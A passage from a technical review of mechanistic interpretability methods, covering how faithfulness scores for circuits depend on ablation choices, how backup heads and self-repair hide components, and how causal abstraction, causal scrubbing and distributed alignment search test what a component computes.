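Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness for two different purposes. Some want the components that help with a task, while others want every component that affects it, including those that hurt. The benchmark therefore has two scores. Both average over circuits $C_k$ that contain a share $k$ of the model's edges, so that a method can't do well merely because of a convenient circuit size:

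$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) is better, while the best possible CMD (circuit–model distance) is 0. If a method's circuits scored 1.2 at every size, its CPR would be 1.2 and its CMD 0.2. These circuits would produce a larger logit difference than the model itself, which improves CPR but worsens CMD.

On this track, attribution methods and methods that use optimisation to learn which edges to mask did best. The second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a named variable, by changing the activations at the proposed location and checking whether the output changes as it should. Distributed alignment search, which uses supervision to learn the relevant directions, did best there. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn directions without labels, did no better than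 the ordinary coordinates of the model's activations.

The benchmark gives good evidence that some methods are better than others at finding small subgraphs with high scores. Whether they are also better at finding mechanisms depends on what the scores measure.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that go into any faithfulness score. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what value to insert, and at which token positions. They also choose whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. In a review of seven well-known studies, no two made the same six choices.

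Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit. The original score of 87% came from mean ablation of heads at specific token positions. Other reasonable combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score considerably. Ablating at every position lowered it, and so did resampling instead of averaging, although the effect of resampling was statistically significant only for heads. The original hypothesis specifies both edges and positions, and the combination that best matches it had a median score well over 100%.

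The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%, but averaging the two percentages (75% and 500%) gives 288%. The original study divided averages, the method that gives 85% here. The IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found extreme scores in the tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts, and the middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points.

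Some of these differences arise because each ablation tests a different claim. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The model uses one of its edges only for the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it.

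This also explains why Conmy and colleagues found, puzzlingly, that ACDC recovered the circuits in such compiled models perfectly with zero ablation but did poorly with resampled values. Their reference circuits contained the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the edges needed under resampling as the reference, and adapted two rival methods to work on edges, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a task. For IOI, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes deciding to output a name, while mean ablation tests only the choice between names.

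### One task, several mechanisms

The usual workflow averages each edge's importance over a whole dataset and returns one circuit, which assumes that the model handles every example the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this assumption, first by mixing two tasks that rely on different mechanisms, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition.

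A search on an equal mixture of the two datasets returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. It was impossible to tell from the scores that the search had mostly merged two circuits.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter but not the relation between input and answer. One set of entity-binding variants differed in which box the question was about, from the first to the eighth. For each variant, they found a circuit with EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested it on 200 new prompts from a related variant. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if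 it scored lower than the related variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. This gave 136 pairs of variants, counting each model separately.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. However, only seven pairs failed in both directions. These are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms, because when only one circuit transfers, one mechanism may include the other. The circuits also shared many edges, with a median overlap (shared edges as a fraction of all edges in either circuit) of 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways and 0.54 for pairs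 that transferred both ways. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals are weak evidence of how common the problem is in other tasks.

A circuit found with one prompt template may not describe how the model handles the same task when the prompt is worded differently. Researchers can check this with little extra work by testing the circuit on rephrased prompts. Rai and colleagues also suggest clustering the examples by their edge scores before the search and finding a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which still need to be tested.

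### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. They used four published circuits in language models, including the one for IOI, and ten small models with known mechanisms. For each, they made alternative circuits of equal size by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit.

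They scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they replaced all values outside the circuit with resampled ones and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For the "greater than" task, they instead measured how often the circuit's answer was correct. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the better divergence score did worse on this second measure. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs among those in which both circuits were alternatives.

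| Task | Scored with resampling | Scored with mean ablation | Scored with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring completion | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| Ten models with known mechanisms | 0.7–16.3 | 1.1–21.6 | 8.4–70.2 |

Geng and colleagues also compared the known mechanisms with the altered versions. In one model, scoring with zero ablation misranked the two circuits in 72% of comparisons, and the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often than the other on average. The known circuits agree with their models at least 97% of the time, so in most of these cases the altered circuit must have scored higher. With resampling, misranking occurred in at most 9.3% of comparisons in any of the ten models, and the average loss in agreement was never more than 0.34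 percentage points.

The errors were more frequent among circuits found by search methods. For EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a method that learns edge masks, resampling misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs on the four language-model tasks. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the replaced signals, which give the remaining components inputs they would not receive in normal operation. A circuit can score well because it suits these inputs. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 misrankings reversed. They had chosen these 100 cases because the misrankings were persistent, so the result supports the explanation but does not show how much of the overall error it accounts for.

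"Worse" here means agreeing less often with the model's answers, but a circuit could agree more often and still have less in common with the true mechanism. Agreement is also measured with resampled values outside the circuit, so it does not test the intact model directly. When the faithfulness score uses zeros instead, the results of Miller and colleagues suggest that the two measures will disagree. The resampling column is therefore the fairer test, although some misranking there may arise only because KL divergence and agreement measure different things. The low misranking rates in that column suggest that faithfulness usually identifies the better of two circuits when the ablation is the same, but is unreliable for choosing among the outputs of several search methods.

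### Margins of error, and what a high score supports

Many faithfulness scores come without a margin of error, which makes small differences between circuits hard to interpret. Mueller and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues (2024) on whether circuits are sensible objects at all. That work turned criteria for circuits into hypothesis tests, which a circuit passes or fails at a stated error rate. In July 2026, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposed a more general procedure. Researchers first state which population of prompts and interventions their claim is about. The score is then an average over that population, and standard statistics can bound it. For a score between 0 and 1, a margin of $\pm\varepsilon$ with error probability $\delta$ requires

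$$n \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent tests. At 95% confidence, a margin of ±0.05 takes 738 tests and a margin of ±0.02 takes 4,612. With 100 tests, the guaranteed margin is ±0.14, wider than many of the differences that papers report between methods.

This formula assumes that researchers fix the number of tests in advance, but they often look at early results and stop when the score seems good enough, which makes a favourable result more likely. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. A version that adapts to the variance of the results needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simplest version. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem to cause failures, provided they reweight the results. If they test an intervention four times as often as it occurs in the stated population, each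 of those results gets a quarter of the normal weight.

In experiments on the IOI circuit and on image classifiers, this procedure certified some high scores and showed that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. Researchers still have to choose the ablation, and the result depends on that choice. The procedure also requires bounded scores, so for patching it sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A prompt on which the circuit reaches 300% of the model's logit difference then counts as a perfect match, although Miller and colleagues would treat it as a sign that the circuit is wrong.

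A high and precise faithfulness score supports the claim that the chosen edges are sufficient to produce nearly the same result as the full model on similar prompts and with similar replacement values. To show that the behaviour depends on these edges, researchers have to ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. Khadka (2026) ran this test in *MechRL* and also compared circuits with random subgraphs of equal size. The paper trains a single policy to prune edges on 12 behaviours in GPT-2 small and then applies it to new ones. For a simple syllogism, the policy returned a circuit of 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.83. Ablating this circuit removed almost all of the behaviour, and a random subgraph of the same size reproduced none of it.

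After a little further training on the syllogism, however, the policy found a circuit of 290 edges with a higher faithfulness of 0.92. At least 885 edges of the first circuit were therefore dispensable, even though that circuit had passed both controls. Such tests can support a claim about a set of edges without showing that each edge is needed, so minimality needs its own test. They also don't show what information the edges carry. The IOI team had to patch in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with the names moved or replaced to learn that these heads mainly send information about position.

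## Backup components and other reasons an intervention can mislead

The result of ablating a component depends both on whether the model uses it and on how the rest of the model responds. Suppose head A normally adds 4 to the logit difference. Head B, in a later layer, also adds 4, but only when no earlier head has written the answer.

| Heads ablated | A adds | B adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
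| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose head A produces the answer in the intact model, and head B does so only if A fails. Ablating A has no effect because B compensates, and ablating B has no effect because A still works. A researcher who ablates one head at a time may therefore conclude that neither matters, although the model fails when both are ablated. Philosophers call this preemption. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise.

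In the earlier example of an OR gate, by contrast, both inputs are active and either is enough. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and argues that changing one component at a time systematically misses such causes. A null result from a single ablation shows only that the model can do the task without that component when everything else is intact.

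### How models compensate

The IOI study found backup heads in GPT-2 small, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured their effect. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

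McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a larger model and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, and compared the layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit with the fall in that logit after ablation. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. Without compensation, one would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation can also damage later layers that rely on the ablated layer's output.

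Two responses explained the gap. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Only the first response resembles a backup taking over. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3, which was the head's net effect before the ablation. A layer's direct effect best predicted the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance and almost all of the response came from MLPs.

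Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

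Part of this effect comes from layer normalisation, because the scale $S$ that divides the final residual-stream vector is proportional to the vector's length. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so ablating the head shortens the vector and reduces the scale to $S'$. Everything that remains then counts for more. If no other component responds, the logit changes by

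$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the loss disappears although no other head or MLP has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, and they treat the number as a rough indication.

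A few neurons in the last MLP layer also accounted for much of the compensation, though the neurons involved varied by prompt. In Llama-7B, the most active of them offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

It is unclear why models compensate at all. The IOI team had suspected dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same job, and that each does it if the residual stream indicates that it hasn't been done yet. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers also copy names in other text. But previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, so the explanation can't cover every kind of head.

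Partial compensation may do limited harm to circuit discovery. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so they still stand out when compensation halves their scores. Complete compensation is more serious because it can hide a component.

### Testing components after removing others

In the opening example, restoring A's clean output in a corrupted run would reveal its role, but the same test would miss B, whose clean output is 0. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore starts from a known set of primary components $P$ and scores every other component $u$ by how much its importance grows once $P$ is gone:

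$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \text{ ablated} \mid P \text{ removed}) - E(u \text{ ablated} \mid P \text{ present})$$

$E$ measures how much the ablation changes the model's predictions. If we use the logit difference for simplicity, B scores 4 − 0 = 4 when $P$ contains only A. A head that always contributes 3 scores 3 − 3 = 0, even though it matters.

On the IOI task, with the name movers as $P$, the score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. To test whether general disruption could explain the result, the group also removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. With these sets, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. Holding the normalisation scale fixed raised the original figure to 98%, so rescaling doesn't explain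 these backups.

To test whether the selected heads compensate, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight top-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact run. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing random heads instead lowered it by a further 0.27, although that result varied a lot (±0.37).

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, the score's rank correlation with measured compensation was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an induction circuit worked better than adding random heads, but in only five did it work better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads. The method also requires researchers to know the primary components in advance.

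Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that "backup" is too broad a label even for the IOI heads. The original study found that four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers, but three of those four had about the same effect on the logit difference whether or not the name movers were working. Other heads did change when the name movers stopped working. One head's contribution to the logit difference grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from lowering it by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

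A head's measured effect can depend on the state of the rest of the model. Restoring one name mover's clean output in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered it by only 0.29. The gap between these two effects is called an interaction.

Groups of heads also interact, so corrupting one group can have opposite effects depending on whether another is intact. Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted.

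Some common test conditions hide these interactions. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, restoring heads and corrupting them gave almost the same ranking (correlation 0.996). When the names in the IOI prompts were replaced with three unrelated ones, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Interactions were also effectively zero in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, so a circuit-discovery method can do well on such models without handling backups.

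Patching and ablation can give different results even when components don't interact. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for an idealised model whose components' contributions add up. Suppose two components each add 3 to a score on one prompt and −1 on another, and the sign of the total determines the answer. On the second prompt the total is −2. Patching in either component's value from the first prompt raises the total to 2 and flips the answer, while ablating either one only raises it to −1. The effects differ because patching replaces a component's value with its value from the other prompt, a change of 4, while ablation only removes the current value, a change of 1. If only the final answer is recorded, each component therefore appears decisive under patching and irrelevant under ablation.

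### Searching over sets of components

If nobody knows the primary components, a researcher could in principle ablate every combination. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and the number grows quickly with set size. *Slaying the Hydra* proposes two ways to find interactions without testing every combination.

The first is to hold some later components at their clean values during a patch so that they can't compensate. In the opening example, ablating A while holding B at 0 lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, which reveals A's role. In the IOI circuit, the name movers as a group had a smaller effect than the backups under ordinary patching (0.14 against 0.74). Averaging over different choices of which components to hold fixed reversed the order (1.16 against 0.60).

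The second is to patch sets of components and learn which sets matter. The paper's algorithm, JuntaLearner, gives each head a trainable score and repeatedly samples sets of heads, favouring those with high scores. It patches each set, measures how much performance drops and uses gradients to adjust the scores. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only in combination, and shrink as training continues.

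Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared methods on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Necessity measures how much performance the model loses when they patch the circuit, and specificity is that loss minus the average damage to other tasks. They average all scores over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits. Matryoshka Attribution, a rival method, learns by patching everything outside the circuit.

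| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen per task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner did barely better than patching heads one at a time. Its lead is clearer in the first row, but that row uses the best settings found for each task and measure. JuntaLearner's practical advantage on large models is speed. On the slowest task, training on Llama took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. JuntaLearner was slower than exact patching on the two smaller models.

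Starting with large sets improved necessity and specificity on all three models but slightly lowered faithfulness. Holding all eligible later components fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved specificity but lowered the other two. These results support searching over sets more than holding components fixed during the search.

### When the ablation itself does the damage

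The opposite error is to treat a component as important because ablating it breaks something unrelated to its role. Suppose a head writes a value between 4 and 6 on every prompt, and the value carries no information about which name is correct. A later neuron computes max(0, 3 − value), so it is always off. Setting the head's output to zero raises the neuron's output to 3, and if the neuron lowers the right answer's logit, the model may fail. The head would then look like part of the naming circuit. Resample ablation would leave the neuron off, because the replacement value would also be between 4 and 6. The IOI team found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

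Patching in values from real prompts can still produce an abnormal combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc even though each coordinate is normal on its own. They prove that patching enough pairs eventually produces a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common intervention methods on real models, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

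Such a shift doesn't necessarily invalidate the experiment. If the next weight matrix maps the abnormal part to zero, the rest of the model computes as before. The shift is a problem when the abnormal part activates a normally inactive pathway, which can produce either a false failure or a false success. Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones, and in a 7-billion-parameter model this didn't reduce accuracy. The penalty is for methods that learn which directions to patch, so it doesn't fix ordinary ablation. For ablation, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, freezing the normalisation scale, or patching single paths instead of whole components.

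An ablation can also break a task by removing something that many tasks need. On four of the five tasks in Qwen3, removing the heads that one version of EAP-IG found did about as much damage as removing those found by the best methods. But its specificity score was negative on three tasks, so removing these heads generally hurt the other tasks more than the target task.

### Chains of causes

Circuits also describe chains, in which one component affects a second and the second affects the output. Even then, the first component may not affect the output. Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life. The boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder. An ablation with a perfect backup has the same structure. The ablation activates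 the backup and the right answer then depends on the backup, but the answer would have been the same without the ablation.

The inference is safe if the first component can set the second to any of its possible values and every path from the first to the output runs through the second. Mueller expects that single heads and neurons will rarely meet these conditions, because many other paths bypass them. A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output can therefore miss how an intermediate variable arises.

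This happened in a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. The circuit contained a feature for succession in layer 3, but nothing in the circuit fed into it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the metric instead of the model's answer. The new circuit ran from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. It also contained features for numbers in citations, which probably reflect the test data more than they reflect counting. But including every local cause would soon make a circuit too large to understand.

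Each of these problems calls for a different combination of tests:

| Problem | Combination of interventions |
|---|---|
| Two components each supply the answer | Restore each one alone in a corrupted run, then ablate both in a clean run |
| A dormant backup takes over | Ablate the primary component, then test whether the candidate's effect has grown |
| Later layers or normalisation offset the loss | Compare the direct effect with the full effect of ablation, then repeat with the scale frozen |
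| The ablation causes unrelated damage | Repeat with values from other prompts, ablate matched sets of other components, and test other tasks |
| An early cause has no visible effect on the output | Patch it and measure the intermediate component |

Freezing a backup at its clean value while the primary component is removed stops the backup from compensating, but it also creates a combination of activations that the model would not produce on its own. A large effect could therefore come from this abnormal state, so joint interventions need the same checks for unrelated damage as single ones.

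## Testing what a component computes as well as where it is

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a + b + c$, and patching a group of neurons changes its answer. The patch shows that these neurons matter, but they could hold $a$ alone, the partial sum $a + b$, or all three numbers. Researchers test such possibilities by stating an algorithm in advance and predicting how each patch should affect the answer if the network follows it.

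### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* uses this sum to introduce a method with three parts.

- The **high-level model** is the proposed algorithm, written as a small causal model. Here it computes an intermediate variable $S = a + b$ and then outputs $S + c$.
- The **alignment** assigns each variable in the algorithm to a place in the network. Here it assigns $S$ to a group of neurons $L$.
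- An **interchange intervention** runs the network on one input, the base, but gives $L$ the value it takes on another input, the source. The researcher makes the same change to $S$ in the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

The operation on the network is ordinary activation patching, but the algorithm now predicts the exact output. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), $S$ changes from 3 to 9 and the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The network would instead output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if $L$ held only $a$, and 15 if $L$ held all three numbers.

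One swap isn't enough, however. If $L$ held $b + c$, the network would answer 1 + 11 = 12, the same as for $a + b$. The source (4, 5, 7) separates the two hypotheses, because $a + b$ still predicts 12 but $b + c$ predicts 13. The full claim is that the outputs match for every pair of inputs, which for three digits means a million pairs. In practice, researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

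$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output}}{\text{swaps tested}}$$

At 100%, the algorithm is an exact simplification of the network for the interventions tested. *Causal Abstraction* treats lower values as a measure of how closely the algorithm approximates the network.

"Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks" applied the method to models that judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct labels came from an algorithm that compared matching phrases and combined the results up a tree. A model based on BERT labelled 88% of a difficult test set correctly, and a recurrent network 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT model partly followed the tree-shaped algorithm, but revealed no such structure in the recurrent network.

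Even a perfect score on the sum doesn't show that the network has already added $a$ and $b$ at $L$. If $L$ stores them in separate neurons and a later layer adds them, swapping all of $L$ still gives $a' + b' + c$ every time, where primes mark the source's values. To find out, one has to look inside $L$ for a part that carries $a$ alone.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, tests whether the output stays the same when it should. A hypothesis about what information each part of a model carries implies which activations can be replaced without affecting the behaviour. The researcher replaces all of these with values from other inputs and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

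Suppose the hypothesis is that $L$ matters only through $a + b$. On the input (1, 2, 3), we can replace $L$'s activation with its activation from any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8). Parts of the network with no role in the hypothesis can take their values from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the answer stays at 6. If $L$ holds only $a$, the answer changes to 0 + 2 + 3 = 5.

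The usual faithfulness tests resample only the activations outside a circuit. Causal scrubbing also resamples activations inside it, so a circuit can fail the test because its components carry different information from what the researcher supposed. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* used the method to refine explanations of induction in a small language model and of how a model checks whether parentheses balance.

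A high score means little if the hypothesis is vague. If the hypothesis is only that $L$ carries everything about the input, causal scrubbing can replace $L$'s activation only with one from the same input, so nothing changes and the hypothesis passes. The $a + b$ hypothesis also passes both causal scrubbing and interchange interventions when $L$ stores the two numbers separately, because the activation from (0, 3, 8) then gives 0 + 3 + 3 = 6.

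### Distributed alignment search

Both methods need to know where in the network to look for a variable. The simplest approach is to assign each variable its own neurons, but this can reject a correct algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two neurons. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1:

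$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad \text{true if } h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$$

Suppose we align the first input with $h_1$ and use the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). The algorithm predicts "true", because the swap changes the first input to 1. But in the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false". The two disagree only because of the choice of coordinates. The weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, and rotating the activations back gives one coordinate for each input. Swapping the first of these coordinates produces "true".

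Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions $k$ that a variable should occupy.
2. Rotate the layer's activations on the base and the source with a matrix $R$. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
3. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent. The network's own weights stay fixed.
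4. Measure the IIA with the final $R$.

If $R_k$ contains the first $k$ rows of $R$, the activation after the swap is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + R_k^\top R_k\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The other coordinates keep their values from the base. They can hold other variables and activity that Grant and colleagues describe as having no effect on behaviour. Boundless DAS, a later version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number of dimensions, which researchers previously had to set by hand.

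Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects. It should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, as in AABB and ABCD, and "false" if only one does, as in ABCC. For an algorithm that computes separately whether each pair matches, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer. A search over groups of neurons reached only 60%, where chance is about 50%. The group also searched the subspace that represented whether the first pair matched for a smaller part that carried the identity of the first object. The IIA for this was about 51%, which suggests that the network had already computed the match and wasn't just storing the objects.

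The same check gave the opposite result in a BERT model trained to judge entailment, for example that "dog" implies "mammal". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails the other, with an IIA of 100%. But Geiger and colleagues could split it almost perfectly into parts for the two words' identities, with an IIA of up to 98%. They concluded that the subspace stores the two words, not the relation between them. This is the same ambiguity as storing $a$ and $b$ in place of $a + b$, and the first test could not detect it. These figures come from the pairs used to learn the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

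As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. A very wide layer contains enough random directions for DAS to find some that control the output as required.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a swap along a single direction can have the predicted effect without revealing how the network normally works. Their simplest example is a network that receives a number $x$ and returns it:

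$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The signal passes through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ varies with $x$ but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The value $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, with $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 5$ as the source, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the difference in $h_1$ has pushed $h_2$ to a value it never takes in normal operation, but 5 is also the output one would expect if the direction carried $x$.

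MLP layers leave a lot of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each one maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for one direction that carries the order of the two names in the IOI task. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but has no significant role in the known circuit, and the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed. Values above 100% mean the model preferred the wrong name on average.

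| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Answers flipped by the DAS direction | 4.2% | 74.8% |

(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three name movers' queries don't read it. Other heads might.)

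The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the right answer. The residual-stream direction works about as well in either test. The MLP layer could contain two real signals about name order that normally cancel out, and a patch along one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found effective directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect similar directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components.

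This may also explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME's edits work in almost every layer they tested. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening on one direction in the MLP's activations. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the interventions had almost no effect. An edit can therefore work by creating a new route through an MLP layer, whether or not that layer stored the fact.

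### The reply from the developers of DAS

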